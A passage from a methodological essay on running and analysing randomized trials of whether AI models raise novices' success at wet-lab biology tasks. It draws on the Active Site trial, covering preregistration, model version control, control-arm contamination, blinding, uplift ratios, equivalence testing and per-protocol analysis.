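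The most questionable change came after the trial ended, when the researchers lowered the success threshold for producing the harmless virus to a fifth of its original level. They explained that they could give participants only small volumes of a key material, and they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve. This is a fair reason, but they might have known from the pooled data how many people would pass at each level. The published results use the lower threshold, at which 14 people with AI and nine without it succeeded. Only ten people in the AI arm reached the task's milestone for partial success, so at least four of the 14 succeeded without reaching it. The milestone and the success threshold measure different things, and the mismatch may have existed under the original threshold too, but it makes "success" harder to interpret.

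The published counts show that this change did not hide a significant primary result. Four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm completed the core tasks, and the original, stricter threshold could only lower those numbers. In the most favourable case for AI, all four would still pass and all five would fail, giving a one-sided p-value of 0.06. The counts don't rule out a hidden significant result on the virus task alone. If ten of the 14 and two of the nine had met the original threshold, for example, the p-value would be about 0.02.

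Reporting the results under both thresholds would remove this uncertainty, and the guidelines recommend doing so whenever researchers change an outcome or a measure. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the change. This works for changes to scoring and analysis, because the researchers can run the old calculation on the same data. It can't work for the rule change on the second day, which altered what participants did. For a change like that, the best a team can do is make it early, apply it to everyone and record the reason on the day.

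### Registering sensitive studies

A public plan could reveal which dangerous abilities a company is testing, or describe a task that would help an attacker. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), run a secure registration service. Independent experts would review the methods before data collection, and the service would store the plans where legitimate auditors, but not the public, could read them.

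Unlike ordinary registration, independent review would have someone outside the team question the plan. A reviewer of the Active Site plan might have asked what would happen if the pilot's success rates were too optimistic, while there was still time to recruit more people or simplify a task.

Outsiders cannot check a secret registry, so they would have to trust the institute to report that a company had changed its primary outcome, even if the institute depended on that company for early access to its models. An embargo, under which the plan becomes public on a fixed date, partly solves this if the company cannot keep extending it. But some task descriptions may never be safe to publish.

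When it registers, a team can also publish a hash of its plan, a short string of characters that software computes from the file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, so an auditor who is shown the plan later can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the file. Hashes are already in routine use. A change log in the AEA RCT Registry (2025), which the American Economic Association runs for social science experiments, lists two hashes (MD5 and SHA-1) for an uploaded analysis plan.

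MD5 and SHA-1 are adequate when the registry holds the document itself, but a secret plan needs a newer type of hash such as SHA-256. Cryptographers have shown how to construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest team could prepare two plans and later reveal the more convenient one. With any type of hash, a team could cheat more simply by registering ten secret plans, each with a different primary outcome, and revealing only the one that succeeded, which brings back the 40% false-alarm rate. To prevent this, a registry has to tie each hash to an identified study and publish how many plans that study has registered. Someone with access also needs to read the plans, because nobody can tell from the hashes whether two entries describe the same experiment.

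Much of a plan would be of almost no use to an attacker, including the sample size, the smallest effect of concern, the exclusions, the statistical test and the decision rule. A company can register these openly, describe the primary outcome in general terms, put the task details and exact pass marks in a locked appendix, and publish the appendix's hash. An institute could then confirm that the appendix existed before data collection and matched the study as run. Outsiders would have to rely on the institute only for the appendix.

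## Running the study so that it can be repeated

A registered plan tells other researchers what a team intended. To repeat the study they also need to know what the team did, and repeating a study can mean any of three things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives each its own name:

- Reproducibility means that someone who runs the same analysis on the same data gets the same numbers.
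- Robustness means that the conclusion survives when someone analyses the same data in other defensible ways.
- Replicability means that a new study of the same question, with new participants, finds a similar result.

To make an uplift study reproducible, the team has to keep the raw data, the code for every cleaning and analysis step, and the version number of each piece of software. Coding errors are a risk even in fields that require authors to share data and code. The guidelines cite a review of economics and political science that found non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of articles.

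Robustness depends on how much detail the team records. For example, other researchers could apply both the original and the lowered threshold for Active Site's virus task if they had the measured quantity for each sample, but not if they had only a list of passes and failures. The guidelines also cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. Reanalyses of an uplift study are therefore likely to confirm the direction of the effect more often than its size.

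Only about half of published claims in those sciences replicate, and the effects in the new studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. A team that wants to replicate a rise from 5% to 25% should therefore plan for a smaller rise. With an alpha of 0.05 and 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% requires 228 people per arm, compared with 77 for the original rise. By the time a team repeats a study of AI, the provider may also have withdrawn the model, and people may have become better at using such models.

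A study that passes one of these tests may fail the others. For example, if a third of the control arm secretly used AI, the analysis would still give the same number every time anyone ran it.

### Holding the treatment constant

Study participants with "access to AI" receive a model and everything the provider or research team has built around it, and any part of this can change. The safest choice is a model snapshot, a fixed version that researchers can identify exactly. Developers often offer dated snapshots through an API, a connection that lets a team's own software send requests to the model. If the model is open-weight, the team can keep a copy. Consumer apps may switch models without notice. A team that uses an API usually has to supply its own chat interface, and McCaslin and colleagues advise testing it rigorously because participants use an AI tool more when it is easy and enjoyable.

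A snapshot fixes only the model. The team also has to control several other things:

- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The team should save its full text, or note that the provider keeps it secret.
- Tools let a model search the web, run code or examine photographs. Everyone in the AI arm should have the same ones.
- Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a model that began to refuse many more requests after an update. The team could no longer get the earlier snapshot.
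- Usage limits may block heavy users or move them to a weaker model, which reduces the treatment for the people who rely on it most. The team should buy enough capacity to avoid this.
- Training in the use of AI should be the same for everyone and come before randomization.

Providers do not always announce changes to a model, so it helps to send it the same 50 harmless test questions every morning. The answers will vary a little even if nothing has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. But if the model refused two of the questions last week and refuses ten today, the team should contact the provider before the next session.

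Hong and colleagues instead let participants in the AI arm switch freely between the three companies' models. OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. Switching may have raised performance, because participants could check one model's answer against another's. McCaslin and colleagues point out that this design may not suit a company assessing the risk of its own model, because nobody can tell how much each model contributed to performance.

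### When a provider changes the model

If an update reaches all AI users at once, the comparison between the arms is still valid, because the two groups still differ only in access to AI. However, the trial now measures the effect of access to a sequence of models.

In the Active Site trial, participants in the AI arm had GPT-5 for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Everyone had started together, so the whole arm got each new model at the same stage of the trial.

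The mix of models still differed between tasks. The median time to succeed at growing cells was about 31 days in the AI arm, and GPT-5 arrived on day 43, so most of those successes came before it was available. The task of measuring genetic material opened only at session 23, and GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. The trial therefore cannot serve as a test of GPT-5 or of the models that preceded it. A dated log of model changes helps readers work out which models were available during each task. The paper's text dates GPT-5's arrival to 7 August, the start of week seven, but a figure caption puts it in week five.

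A model update does more damage to a study if it reaches some people in the AI arm before others. Suppose 40 of the 80 people in the arm receive a new model, and the success rate is 10% with the old model and 30% with the new one. The arm's overall success rate is then 20%, which isn't the rate for either model. If the provider chose the 40 accounts at random, comparing the AI arm with the control arm would still estimate the average effect of this accidental mixture. But a provider may update paying customers or heavy users first, and comparing the two halves of the AI arm would then mix the new model's effect with existing differences between the users.

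An update during the study does the most damage in a trial that compares two models. If the provider redirects requests for the older model to the newer one without notice, both arms receive the same treatment and the results won't show a real difference between the models. An update can also affect only the control arm, for example when participants in that arm use a search engine that adds AI summaries halfway through the study.

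Paskov and colleagues describe calls for providers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label every configuration change. Researchers cannot enforce this, so they should ask for a written commitment before recruiting. If a change is unavoidable, they can make it for everyone at once, between two sessions, and record the time. Teams that recruit in batches should randomize within each batch so that both arms take part during the same weeks. Otherwise, one arm might have more people who took part after an update.

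### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Contamination occurs when people in the control arm use AI themselves. Spillover occurs when they get help from AI indirectly, for instance through a friend in the AI arm who passes on a model's advice. Both are harder to prevent than in a drug trial, where people in the control arm usually cannot get the drug.

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and smartphones to use in the laboratory. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every known AI tool for the control arm, including the AI summaries above search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions. Software recorded the sites and applications they used. The two arms worked in separate spaces.

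These controls covered 20 hours a week. For the other 148, the researchers relied on a rule against using AI or studying at home. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported using AI to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The true number may be higher, because some people will not admit to breaking a rule. The survey also probably missed some people who had already left, since only 127 of the 153 participants took a reasoning test at the end of the trial.

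Excluding the four did not change any of the conclusions. Given the published counts, it could not have made the main result significant either. Even if all four had been among the five controls who completed the core tasks, removing them would leave one success among 72 controls and four among 77 AI users, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.20.

Heavier contamination would matter much more. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, and 20% of controls cheat and gain the full benefit. The control arm's success rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 9%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 16. The last column of the table gives the sample needed to detect the reduced difference with an alpha of 0.05 and 95% power.

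| Controls who use AI | Control success rate | Measured uplift | Ratio (U) | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 points | 5.0 | 77 |
| 5% | 6% | 19 points | 4.2 | 88 |
| 10% | 7% | 18 points | 3.6 | 102 |
| 20% | 9% | 16 points | 2.8 | 137 |
| 40% | 13% | 12 points | 1.9 | 272 |

The difference in percentage points shrinks in proportion to the share of controls who cheat, but the ratio falls faster, dropping by almost half if 20% of them cheat. People in the AI arm who never use the model also reduce the measured uplift, because they perform like controls.

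When AI does help, contamination (control participants using AI) shrinks the measured uplift and makes the AI look safer than it is. A company that would like to find no uplift has little reason to prevent this, so outsiders should ask for evidence that the control arm did not use AI. A firewall log is better evidence than a signed promise, but it does not cover what participants do on their phones at home.

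Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an amnesty, a period after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. It will probably work best after everyone has received their final payment. Someone outside the research team can collect the answers, and the questions should cover AI use at home and help from other participants. The researchers need to link each admission to a participant's code, because a fully anonymous survey would give them only the total number of admissions.

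Practitioners also suggest removing people who broke the rules. This can create a new bias, because the control participants who cheat may be the most determined or the ones who were struggling. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and report a second result without them.

A team can limit spillover by recruiting from many places, so that fewer participants know one another, and by running the arms at different times or in different rooms. But separate rooms can bias the comparison between arms. McCaslin and colleagues warn that one person's mistake with shared laboratory equipment can ruin other people's samples. If each arm has its own room, a contaminated workstation or faulty incubator affects only one arm, and the damage looks like an effect of AI. To reduce this risk, the arms can swap rooms halfway through, and staff can log every equipment fault. In classrooms and offices,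 where people are bound to talk, randomizing whole groups may be better, although it takes more participants.

### Assigning people to arms

Randomization can fail if staff know which arm the next person will join. A recruiter who knows that the next place is in the AI arm might, without meaning to, save it for a promising applicant. Concealed allocation prevents this by hiding each assignment until the person has enrolled. Small blocks can reveal the next assignment even when the list is secret. In blocks of four with two places per arm, anyone who sees the first two people in a block join the AI arm knows the next two will be controls.

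In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician ran the randomization program and uploaded the results directly to the study database, which hid them from the staff. The trial also randomized everyone in one batch, so there was no next assignment for staff to guess. Hong and colleagues chose public random numbers in advance and published the program, so others can check it against those numbers.

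### Scoring without knowing the arm

A scorer who expects AI to help may be more generous to borderline work from the AI arm. To guard against this, Hong and colleagues gave each participant a secret code for submitting samples and a separate nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for use in the laboratory. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, but they took no part in the study's design, scoring or analysis. Staff then assessed the samples in batches that mixed the two arms. Batching mattered because the AI arm grew cells successfully about six days sooner, so an early sample was more likely to come from that arm.

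Written work is harder to disguise. The guidelines recommend removing identifying data from files, shuffling the order and using scorers who have no other role in the study. Even so, a scorer may recognise a language model's style. Researchers can check for this by asking scorers, after they mark each piece, to guess which arm it came from. If they are right about 70 pieces in 100, the blinding has partly failed, and the study should report that.

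Two people should score at least a sample of the work independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when successes are rare. Suppose each scorer passes 10 attempts out of 100, and they agree on five of the passes. They also agree on 85 failures, so their overall agreement is 90%. But two scorers who each passed 10 attempts at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

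κ = (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The guidelines suggest setting a minimum in advance, such as 0.70 for the intraclass correlation, a similar measure. They also recommend practice sessions before scoring begins and checks for drift, because scorers can become stricter or more lenient over time. One way to check is to slip in work that the scorers have already marked.

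Scoring errors can reduce the measured uplift even if they are unrelated to the study arm. If scorers wrongly pass one failed attempt in 20, true success rates of 5% and 25% become 9.75% and 28.75%, and the ratio between them falls from 5 to about 2.9. Measuring instruments avoid some of these errors, and Hong and colleagues used them for most outcomes. For two of the tasks, participants also submitted their own calculations, which staff checked.

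### What participants expect

Participants can tell whether they are using an AI system, so the results include expectancy effects, which are changes in performance caused by what people believe about their treatment. Someone with AI might persist longer because success seems possible, or might stop checking their work. Someone in the control arm might try harder to show they can manage without AI, or might give up because they feel disadvantaged.

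Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Paskov and colleagues describe a choice between controlling for expectations as a distortion and accepting them as part of realistic use. If the decision is about releasing a model, the estimate should include the confidence people get from knowing they have AI, because a would-be attacker would know it too. It should not include the control arm's disappointment, because an attacker without AI has not been denied it by random assignment. If disappointed controls give up early, the trial will overstate the uplift.

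To check whether controls become discouraged, researchers can ask participants before and after assignment what they expect, and compare how long the two arms actively work. In the Active Site trial, both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, which suggests that the controls did not become much more discouraged than the AI users. These are participants' own ratings, so they can't rule out a small effect.

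Blinding is more practical in a trial that compares two models, because participants in both arms can use the same interface with the model's name hidden. Some may still recognise a model from its style or speed.

### Records to keep

Records are much easier to collect during a study than to reconstruct later, and some are impossible to recover. Anthropic's Claude did not offer the file exports that Hong and colleagues needed, so their count of uploaded images covers only the OpenAI and Google models. Some of the four in ten participants who appeared never to have uploaded an image may have sent one to Claude. A pilot should therefore test the exports as well as the tasks.

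| Subject | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The program, its random seed, the date, the ratio between arms, who ran it and who could see the result |
| AI system | The exact version, settings, system prompt, tools, safeguards, usage limits and interface |
| Model changes | The date and time, who received each change, and the answers to the daily test questions |
| Participants | One code per person across all files, attendance, and reasons for leaving. The list linking codes to names belongs in a separate, secure place |
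| Use of AI | Full conversations, uploaded files and active time |
| Rule-breaking | Attempts to reach blocked sites, admissions, and what staff decided in each case |
| Laboratory | Room assignments, equipment faults and shortages of supplies |
| Scoring | Raw measurements, each scorer's separate marks, and their guesses about the arm |
| Analysis | Untouched data, a description of every variable, and all versions of the code |

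How much of this a team can safely publish is a separate question, but it should keep all of it. The guidelines describe four levels of transparency and hold that the strength of a study's claims should depend on the level it reaches:

1. Disclosure: the researchers state whether they followed each open-science practice, such as registration or data sharing, and how.
2. Sharing: they deposit the plan, data, code and materials where others can use them.
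3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the deposits are complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that registration came before data collection.
4. Repeatability: independent researchers test whether the result is reproducible, robust and replicable.

The Active Site trial meets the first level and much of the second. Hong and colleagues link to their registration appendix, analysis plan and code, with instructions for rerunning the analyses. They do not mention a file of individual results in their data statement. They also do not report that anyone outside the team has rerun the code, although anyone can reproduce the main p-value from the published counts.

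Replicating a laboratory trial is far more expensive. In Active Site's trial, 55% of participants with the internet alone succeeded at the cell-growing task, compared with 69% of those with AI. If those are the true rates, a new trial would need about 197 people per arm for 80% power with a two-sided alpha of 0.05. That is more than twice as many as Active Site recruited.

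## Analysing the results

Researchers can compare two success rates in three ways. The uplift ratio (U) is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. The risk difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, in percentage points. The odds ratio does the same division as U but with odds, which are successes divided by failures. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 with only the internet completed the core tasks, which gives:

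- U = (4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.79
- Risk difference = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points
- Odds ratio = (4/73) ÷ (5/71) = 0.78

The odds ratio is close to U here because few people succeeded, but the two differ more when success is common. On the cell-growing task, U was 1.25 and the odds ratio was 1.79, so a reader who mistook the odds ratio for U would think AI had raised the success rate by 79% instead of 25%. Research papers often report odds ratios because the standard statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them, but few people think in odds, and a safety decision should not depend on odds ratios alone.

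### The interval around the ratio

Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for U on the core tasks, calculated with the Koopman method. For each possible ratio, the method finds the pair of success rates with that ratio that best fits the data, and keeps the ratio if the observed counts are reasonably close to those expected under that pair of rates.

For a ratio of 2.62, the best-fitting completion rates are about 3.2% without AI and 8.4% with it. At those rates, the expected counts are 2.4 completions in the internet arm and 6.4 in the AI arm, which are only just compatible with the actual counts of five and four. At the other end of the range, a ratio of 0.24 corresponds to rates of about 9.4% without AI and 2.2% with it.

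The interval for the difference, from 9.9 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better, is a better guide than the ratio to how many more people might succeed. A ratio as high as 2.62 fits the data only if the true baseline is lower than the observed 6.6%, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two and conclude that AI might raise completion to 17%.

The table gives all three measures for each outcome. The counts can be calculated from the published ratios and differences, and the odds ratios from the counts.

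| Outcome | Internet arm (of 76) | AI arm (of 77) | U | Difference (points) | Odds ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | −1.4 | 0.78 | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 4.2 | 1.30 | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 13.6 | 1.79 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | −2.8 | 0.82 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 6.3 | 1.65 | 0.192 |
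| Measuring genetic material | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 3.8 | 1.65 | 0.290 |

### Whether U is comparable across tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose U as the main measure of harmful uplift. They argue that because U has no units, people can compare it across tasks and studies that measure performance differently. But the Active Site results show that a task can have a higher U even when AI helps fewer additional people succeed. Measuring genetic material has the highest U in the table, although only three more people succeeded with AI than without it. Growing cells has a lower U, although 11 more people succeeded.

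The baseline rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If the smallest effect of concern is set at a U of 5, a rise from 25% to 100% would fall below the threshold, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% would meet it.

U has another weakness when the outcome is a score, because a ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale means no performance at all. Suppose graders mark plans from 1 to 5, and the average rises from 2 without AI to 4 with it. U is 2. If the five grades had been numbered 0 to 4 instead, the averages would be 1 and 3, and U would be 3. Vaccaro and colleagues include subjective quality scores among the measures that U makes comparable, but U cannot make these scores comparable when its value depends on how the grades are numbered.

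On multiple-choice tests, U can depend heavily on whether the analyst corrects for guessing. With four options per question, guessing alone scores 25% on average. If controls score 30% and people with AI score 50%, U is 1.7. A standard correction, which sets the guessing score to zero, changes the scores to 6.7% and 33.3%, and U becomes 5. The same answers would fall well short of a fivefold threshold without the correction and meet it with the correction.

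U is useful when success is rare and the outcome is a real count. If the number of people attempting something harmful stayed the same, doubling their success rate would double the expected number of successes. But readers still need both success rates to interpret U. For most uplift studies, the difference between the success rates in percentage points is the better main measure, with U reported beside it. For graded work, the difference between average scores doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is set.

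### When nobody in the control arm succeeds

If no control participant succeeds, calculating U requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues propose treating the result as infinite and reading it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, which calls for the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a novice who could not have done the task without AI. However, a study can observe only that nobody in a particular sample succeeded, not that they could not have.

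If none of 20 controls succeeds and one of 20 people with AI does, U is infinite and the result is flagged. But if AI made no difference, the one person who succeeded was equally likely to be in either arm, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5. The 20 failures in the control group also don't show that the task is impossible without AI. A true success rate of 14% would still produce no successes in a group of 20 about 5% of the time, so the data are compatible with any baseline up to about 14%.

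The flag would often be raised even if the model gave no help. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial with 20 people per arm has a 36% chance of no successes among the controls and a 64% chance of at least one with AI. Both happen, and so trigger the flag, in 23% of trials. For a trial of any size, there is a success rate at which the false-alarm rate reaches 25%, compared with the 5% that researchers normally accept.

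U can also fail to rise when the evidence of a dangerous capability gets stronger. If 12 of the 20 people with AI succeed and one control does, U is 12. It would be infinite if only one person with AI and no controls succeeded, although that is far weaker evidence.

Some analysts avoid dividing by zero by adding a small number to each count. Adding 0.5 successes and 0.5 failures to each arm turns one success against none into a U of 3, but adding 0.1 turns it into 11, so the answer comes mostly from the adjustment. It is better to report what the data can support:

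- The counts in each arm, with an upper limit for the baseline rate. Here that is 0 of 20 and about 14%.
- The difference with its interval. One success against none is a difference of 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 12 points worse to 24 points better.
- A lower limit for U, which exists even when the estimate is infinite. For one success against none, the Koopman method gives about 0.27, so AI might even have reduced the success rate. For 12 successes against none, it gives about 3.6, which is strong evidence of uplift.
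- How far the controls got. Twenty people who failed at the last step are different from twenty who never started.

With 20 people per arm and no successes among the controls, at least five people with AI must succeed for a one-sided Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the result is significant, the observed success rate with AI is therefore at least 25%, even if the true rate is 10%. This is why small trials that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

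### Counting everyone or only those who stayed

An intention-to-treat analysis counts all participants in the arm the researchers assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. A per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the plan. On the cell-growing task, only one of the two analyses gave a statistically significant result at the usual threshold.

| Participants | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Difference (points) | One-sided p |
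|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (intention-to-treat) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 | 0.059 |
| Those who stayed (per-protocol) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 | 0.025 |
| Those left out of the second analysis | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | −1.3 | |

The last row is the first row minus the second. Among the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions, AI made no visible difference, and 21 of them failed. Removing them widened the gap between the arms by less than four points, but this moved the p-value below 0.05. Reading the first result as "no effect" and the second as "an effect" gives too much importance to that threshold. Both p-values are also one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.10 and 0.05, and neither is close to the 0.005 threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for novel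 claims.

The intention-to-treat result should normally come first, as the guidelines recommend, because it keeps the comparison that randomization created. In a per-protocol analysis, participants partly select themselves by staying or leaving. For example, if AI has no effect, 50 of 100 people might succeed in each arm, while 20 of those failing in the AI arm get frustrated with the model and leave. The intention-to-treat analysis still compares 50% with 50%, but the per-protocol analysis compares 50 of 80, or 62.5%, with 50% and shows a false uplift of 12.5 percentage points. Similar dropout from the control arm could hide a real uplift.

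Hong and colleagues reduced this risk in several ways. They specified the per-protocol analysis before they knew who was in which arm, and three people who did not know the assignments decided who qualified. Dropout was almost equal in the two arms. However, people who had completed all five tasks qualified even if they then stopped attending, so success could itself put someone in the per-protocol group. At most nine people could have entered that way, too few to have mattered much here, but the rule could matter more in an easier trial, where more people would complete every task.

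The per-protocol result is still relevant to a safety decision. A determined attacker would not drop out after three weeks, so the participants who stayed may resemble real attackers more closely than the full sample does. A company that sees a clear uplift only among those who stayed should investigate it, even if the main analysis was not statistically significant.

Both analyses measure the effect of access to AI. To estimate the effect of using it, researchers can divide the intention-to-treat difference by the difference between the arms in the share of people who used AI. The guidelines suggest this estimate, called the complier-average causal effect, as a secondary check. In the Active Site trial, two people in the AI arm left within 48 hours without opening the tools, and four controls admitted to using AI. The shares are therefore 97.4% and 5.3%, and the difference on the cell-growing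 task rises from 13.6 points to 13.6 ÷ 0.921, or 14.7 points. This assumes that assignment to an arm affects people only through their use of AI. It also counts the four controls' occasional use as full use, so the result is probably slightly too high.

By the end of the trial, participants in the AI arm had gone an average of 33 days without succeeding at growing cells, compared with 39 days in the internet arm (p = 0.02). This comparison uses more information than a count of successes, because it distinguishes someone who succeeded in week three from someone who succeeded in week eight. However, it assumes that people who left would have progressed like those who stayed, and Hong and colleagues had planned it as an exploratory analysis. The evidence that AI helped is therefore moderately good for this task and weak for the others.

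### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

A small trial can produce a non-significant result even when the effect is large. One of the Anthropic studies that Vaccaro and colleagues list had eight people per arm. If three people succeeded with AI and none without it in a trial of that size, the one-sided p-value would be 0.10. A company could then truthfully report no significant difference, even though AI had raised the success rate from zero to more than a third.

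A claim of safety requires an equivalence test. This starts from the assumption that AI has an effect large enough to matter, rather than the ordinary assumption that it has none, so a weak trial will not be enough to reject it. In the usual version, called "two one-sided tests", researchers first set a lower and an upper limit for the effect. They then run one test to rule out an effect below the lower limit and another to rule out an effect above the upper limit, each with an alpha of 0.05. If both effects are ruled out, researchers can conclude that any effect is small in either direction. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval fits between the limits gives the same result.

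To support a safety claim, the team only has to show that the upper limit of the interval lies below the smallest effect of concern.

For Active Site's core tasks, the top of the 90% interval is about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the 95% interval. If the limit were 6 points, only the 90% interval would rule out a dangerous effect, which is a reason for the plan to name the interval as well as the limit.

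What the trial excludes depends on the effect that matters:

- A doubling of the completion rate remains possible, since the 95% interval for U reaches 2.62 and the 90% interval still reaches about 2.2.
- An increase of 15 percentage points lies outside both intervals for the difference. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, gives this figure as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find.
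- A fivefold increase also lies outside the intervals.

The trial was therefore too small to detect a moderate effect but large enough to exclude a very large one on these tasks, with these novices and models. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to look for a benefit from AI and do not report an equivalence limit, so anyone who applies one now would be choosing it after seeing the data.

Choosing a limit also requires a view of how laboratory uplift translates into risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that a limit of 5 is lax. Anyone who considers a doubling of that risk unacceptable should set the limit well below 5.

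A company could pass an equivalence test by choosing a task so hard that nobody in either arm completes it, because the difference would then be zero and its interval narrow. With 77 people in one arm and 76 in the other, the top of the 95% interval would be just under 5 points, so an impossible task would pass a 5-point limit that the real Active Site data failed. Before accepting a claim of safety, readers should ask for evidence that the task could have detected an uplift. One way to provide it is to show that people with some training succeed reasonably often under the same conditions and time limit.

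### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues recorded only nine completions of the core tasks. After seeing the low completion rates, they fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks to use more of their data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values, called a prior, and updates it with the data. The result is a set of probabilities, and a 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and the prior are right.

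The statistical model treats the five tasks as related. It estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards their average, most strongly for the tasks with the least data. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For the core tasks, it gives a ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35). The observed ratio was 0.79, so including the other results moved the estimate from a slight disadvantage to a slight advantage. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

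This interval is for success at a single typical task. Its upper end matches, by coincidence, that of the confidence interval for completing the sequence of three core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62.

That difference matters to anyone who uses the pooled figure to set policy. Hong and colleagues use the upper end to rule out an average uplift above about 2.6 on a task. But small gains can multiply across a chain of tasks. If AI raised the success rate on each of three independent tasks by a factor of 1.42, it would raise the rate of completing all three by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The completion data show no sign of such a rise, but the limit of 2.6 applies to a single task, not to a whole project.

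The pooled estimate gains precision by combining information across tasks, but this relies on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. Five tasks are too few to show how much the effect of AI varies from task to task, so the interval for a new task depends partly on the prior. AI was visibly more useful for growing cells than for assembling DNA, so an average of the two may not describe its effect on either. The researchers compared four versions of the statistical model. Allowing for differences in skill between participants greatly improved the predictions, but linking the tasks barely improved them. All four versions gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though their estimates for individual tasks differed.

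### Progress through the steps

The second additional analysis uses the furthest step each participant reached. For each task, a model estimates a single odds ratio for getting past a step, assuming that AI changes the odds equally at every step. The probability that AI helped people get further ranges from 80.9% to 96.4% across the four tasks. Because the priors were weak, these probabilities correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04. A high probability here doesn't mean that the effect is large.

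The early steps are also easy to pass. Participants pass the first by reporting that they have started the task. On three of the four tasks, they pass the next by requesting materials, even the wrong ones. When assembling DNA, people with AI made their first request sooner than people in the internet arm but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. AI seems to have made people start sooner, which is a weaker finding than making them more capable.

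The pre-registered milestones come later in the work and give weaker evidence that AI helped. For measuring genetic material, 18.2% of the AI arm and 9.2% of the internet arm reached the milestone, a ratio of 1.97 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 4.55). For virus production, the figures were 13.0% with AI and 13.2% without it.

Hong and colleagues label the pooled estimate as post hoc, meaning they chose the analysis after seeing results. They also tested it against alternatives and published the code, so readers can judge it fairly. Researchers can reasonably use the pooled estimate as a best guess when planning the next trial, and the step analysis to decide what that trial should measure, but neither should replace the main result. In a safety setting, even a weak post-hoc sign of uplift is worth following up, while a post-hoc finding that a model is safe deserves more suspicion, particularly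 when it comes from a company that wants to release the model.

### Correcting for several outcomes

Active Site's plan listed four secondary outcomes, one for each task after the first. A Bonferroni correction for four tests can be applied by multiplying each p-value by four instead of lowering alpha. This raises the p-value for the cell-growing result from 0.059 to 0.24 in the full group, and from 0.025 to 0.10 among those who stayed. Holm's method is less severe. It multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never gives a larger adjusted p-value, but here the smallest p-value is the same under both methods.

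Whether to correct p-values for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. Hong and colleagues left theirs uncorrected, which is defensible for someone who was specifically interested in cell growing before the trial began. Correction is needed if someone picks the most striking of four results and uses it to claim that AI helps novices in the laboratory. Reporting both corrected and uncorrected values lets readers use the one that fits their question.

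The same care applies to comparisons between kinds of participant. Nonverbal reasoning had nearly equal odds ratios for success at growing cells in the two arms (1.95 with the internet only and 1.84 with AI), and a direct test of the difference between them gives a p-value of 0.90. The association was statistically significant only in the internet arm, but that is not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

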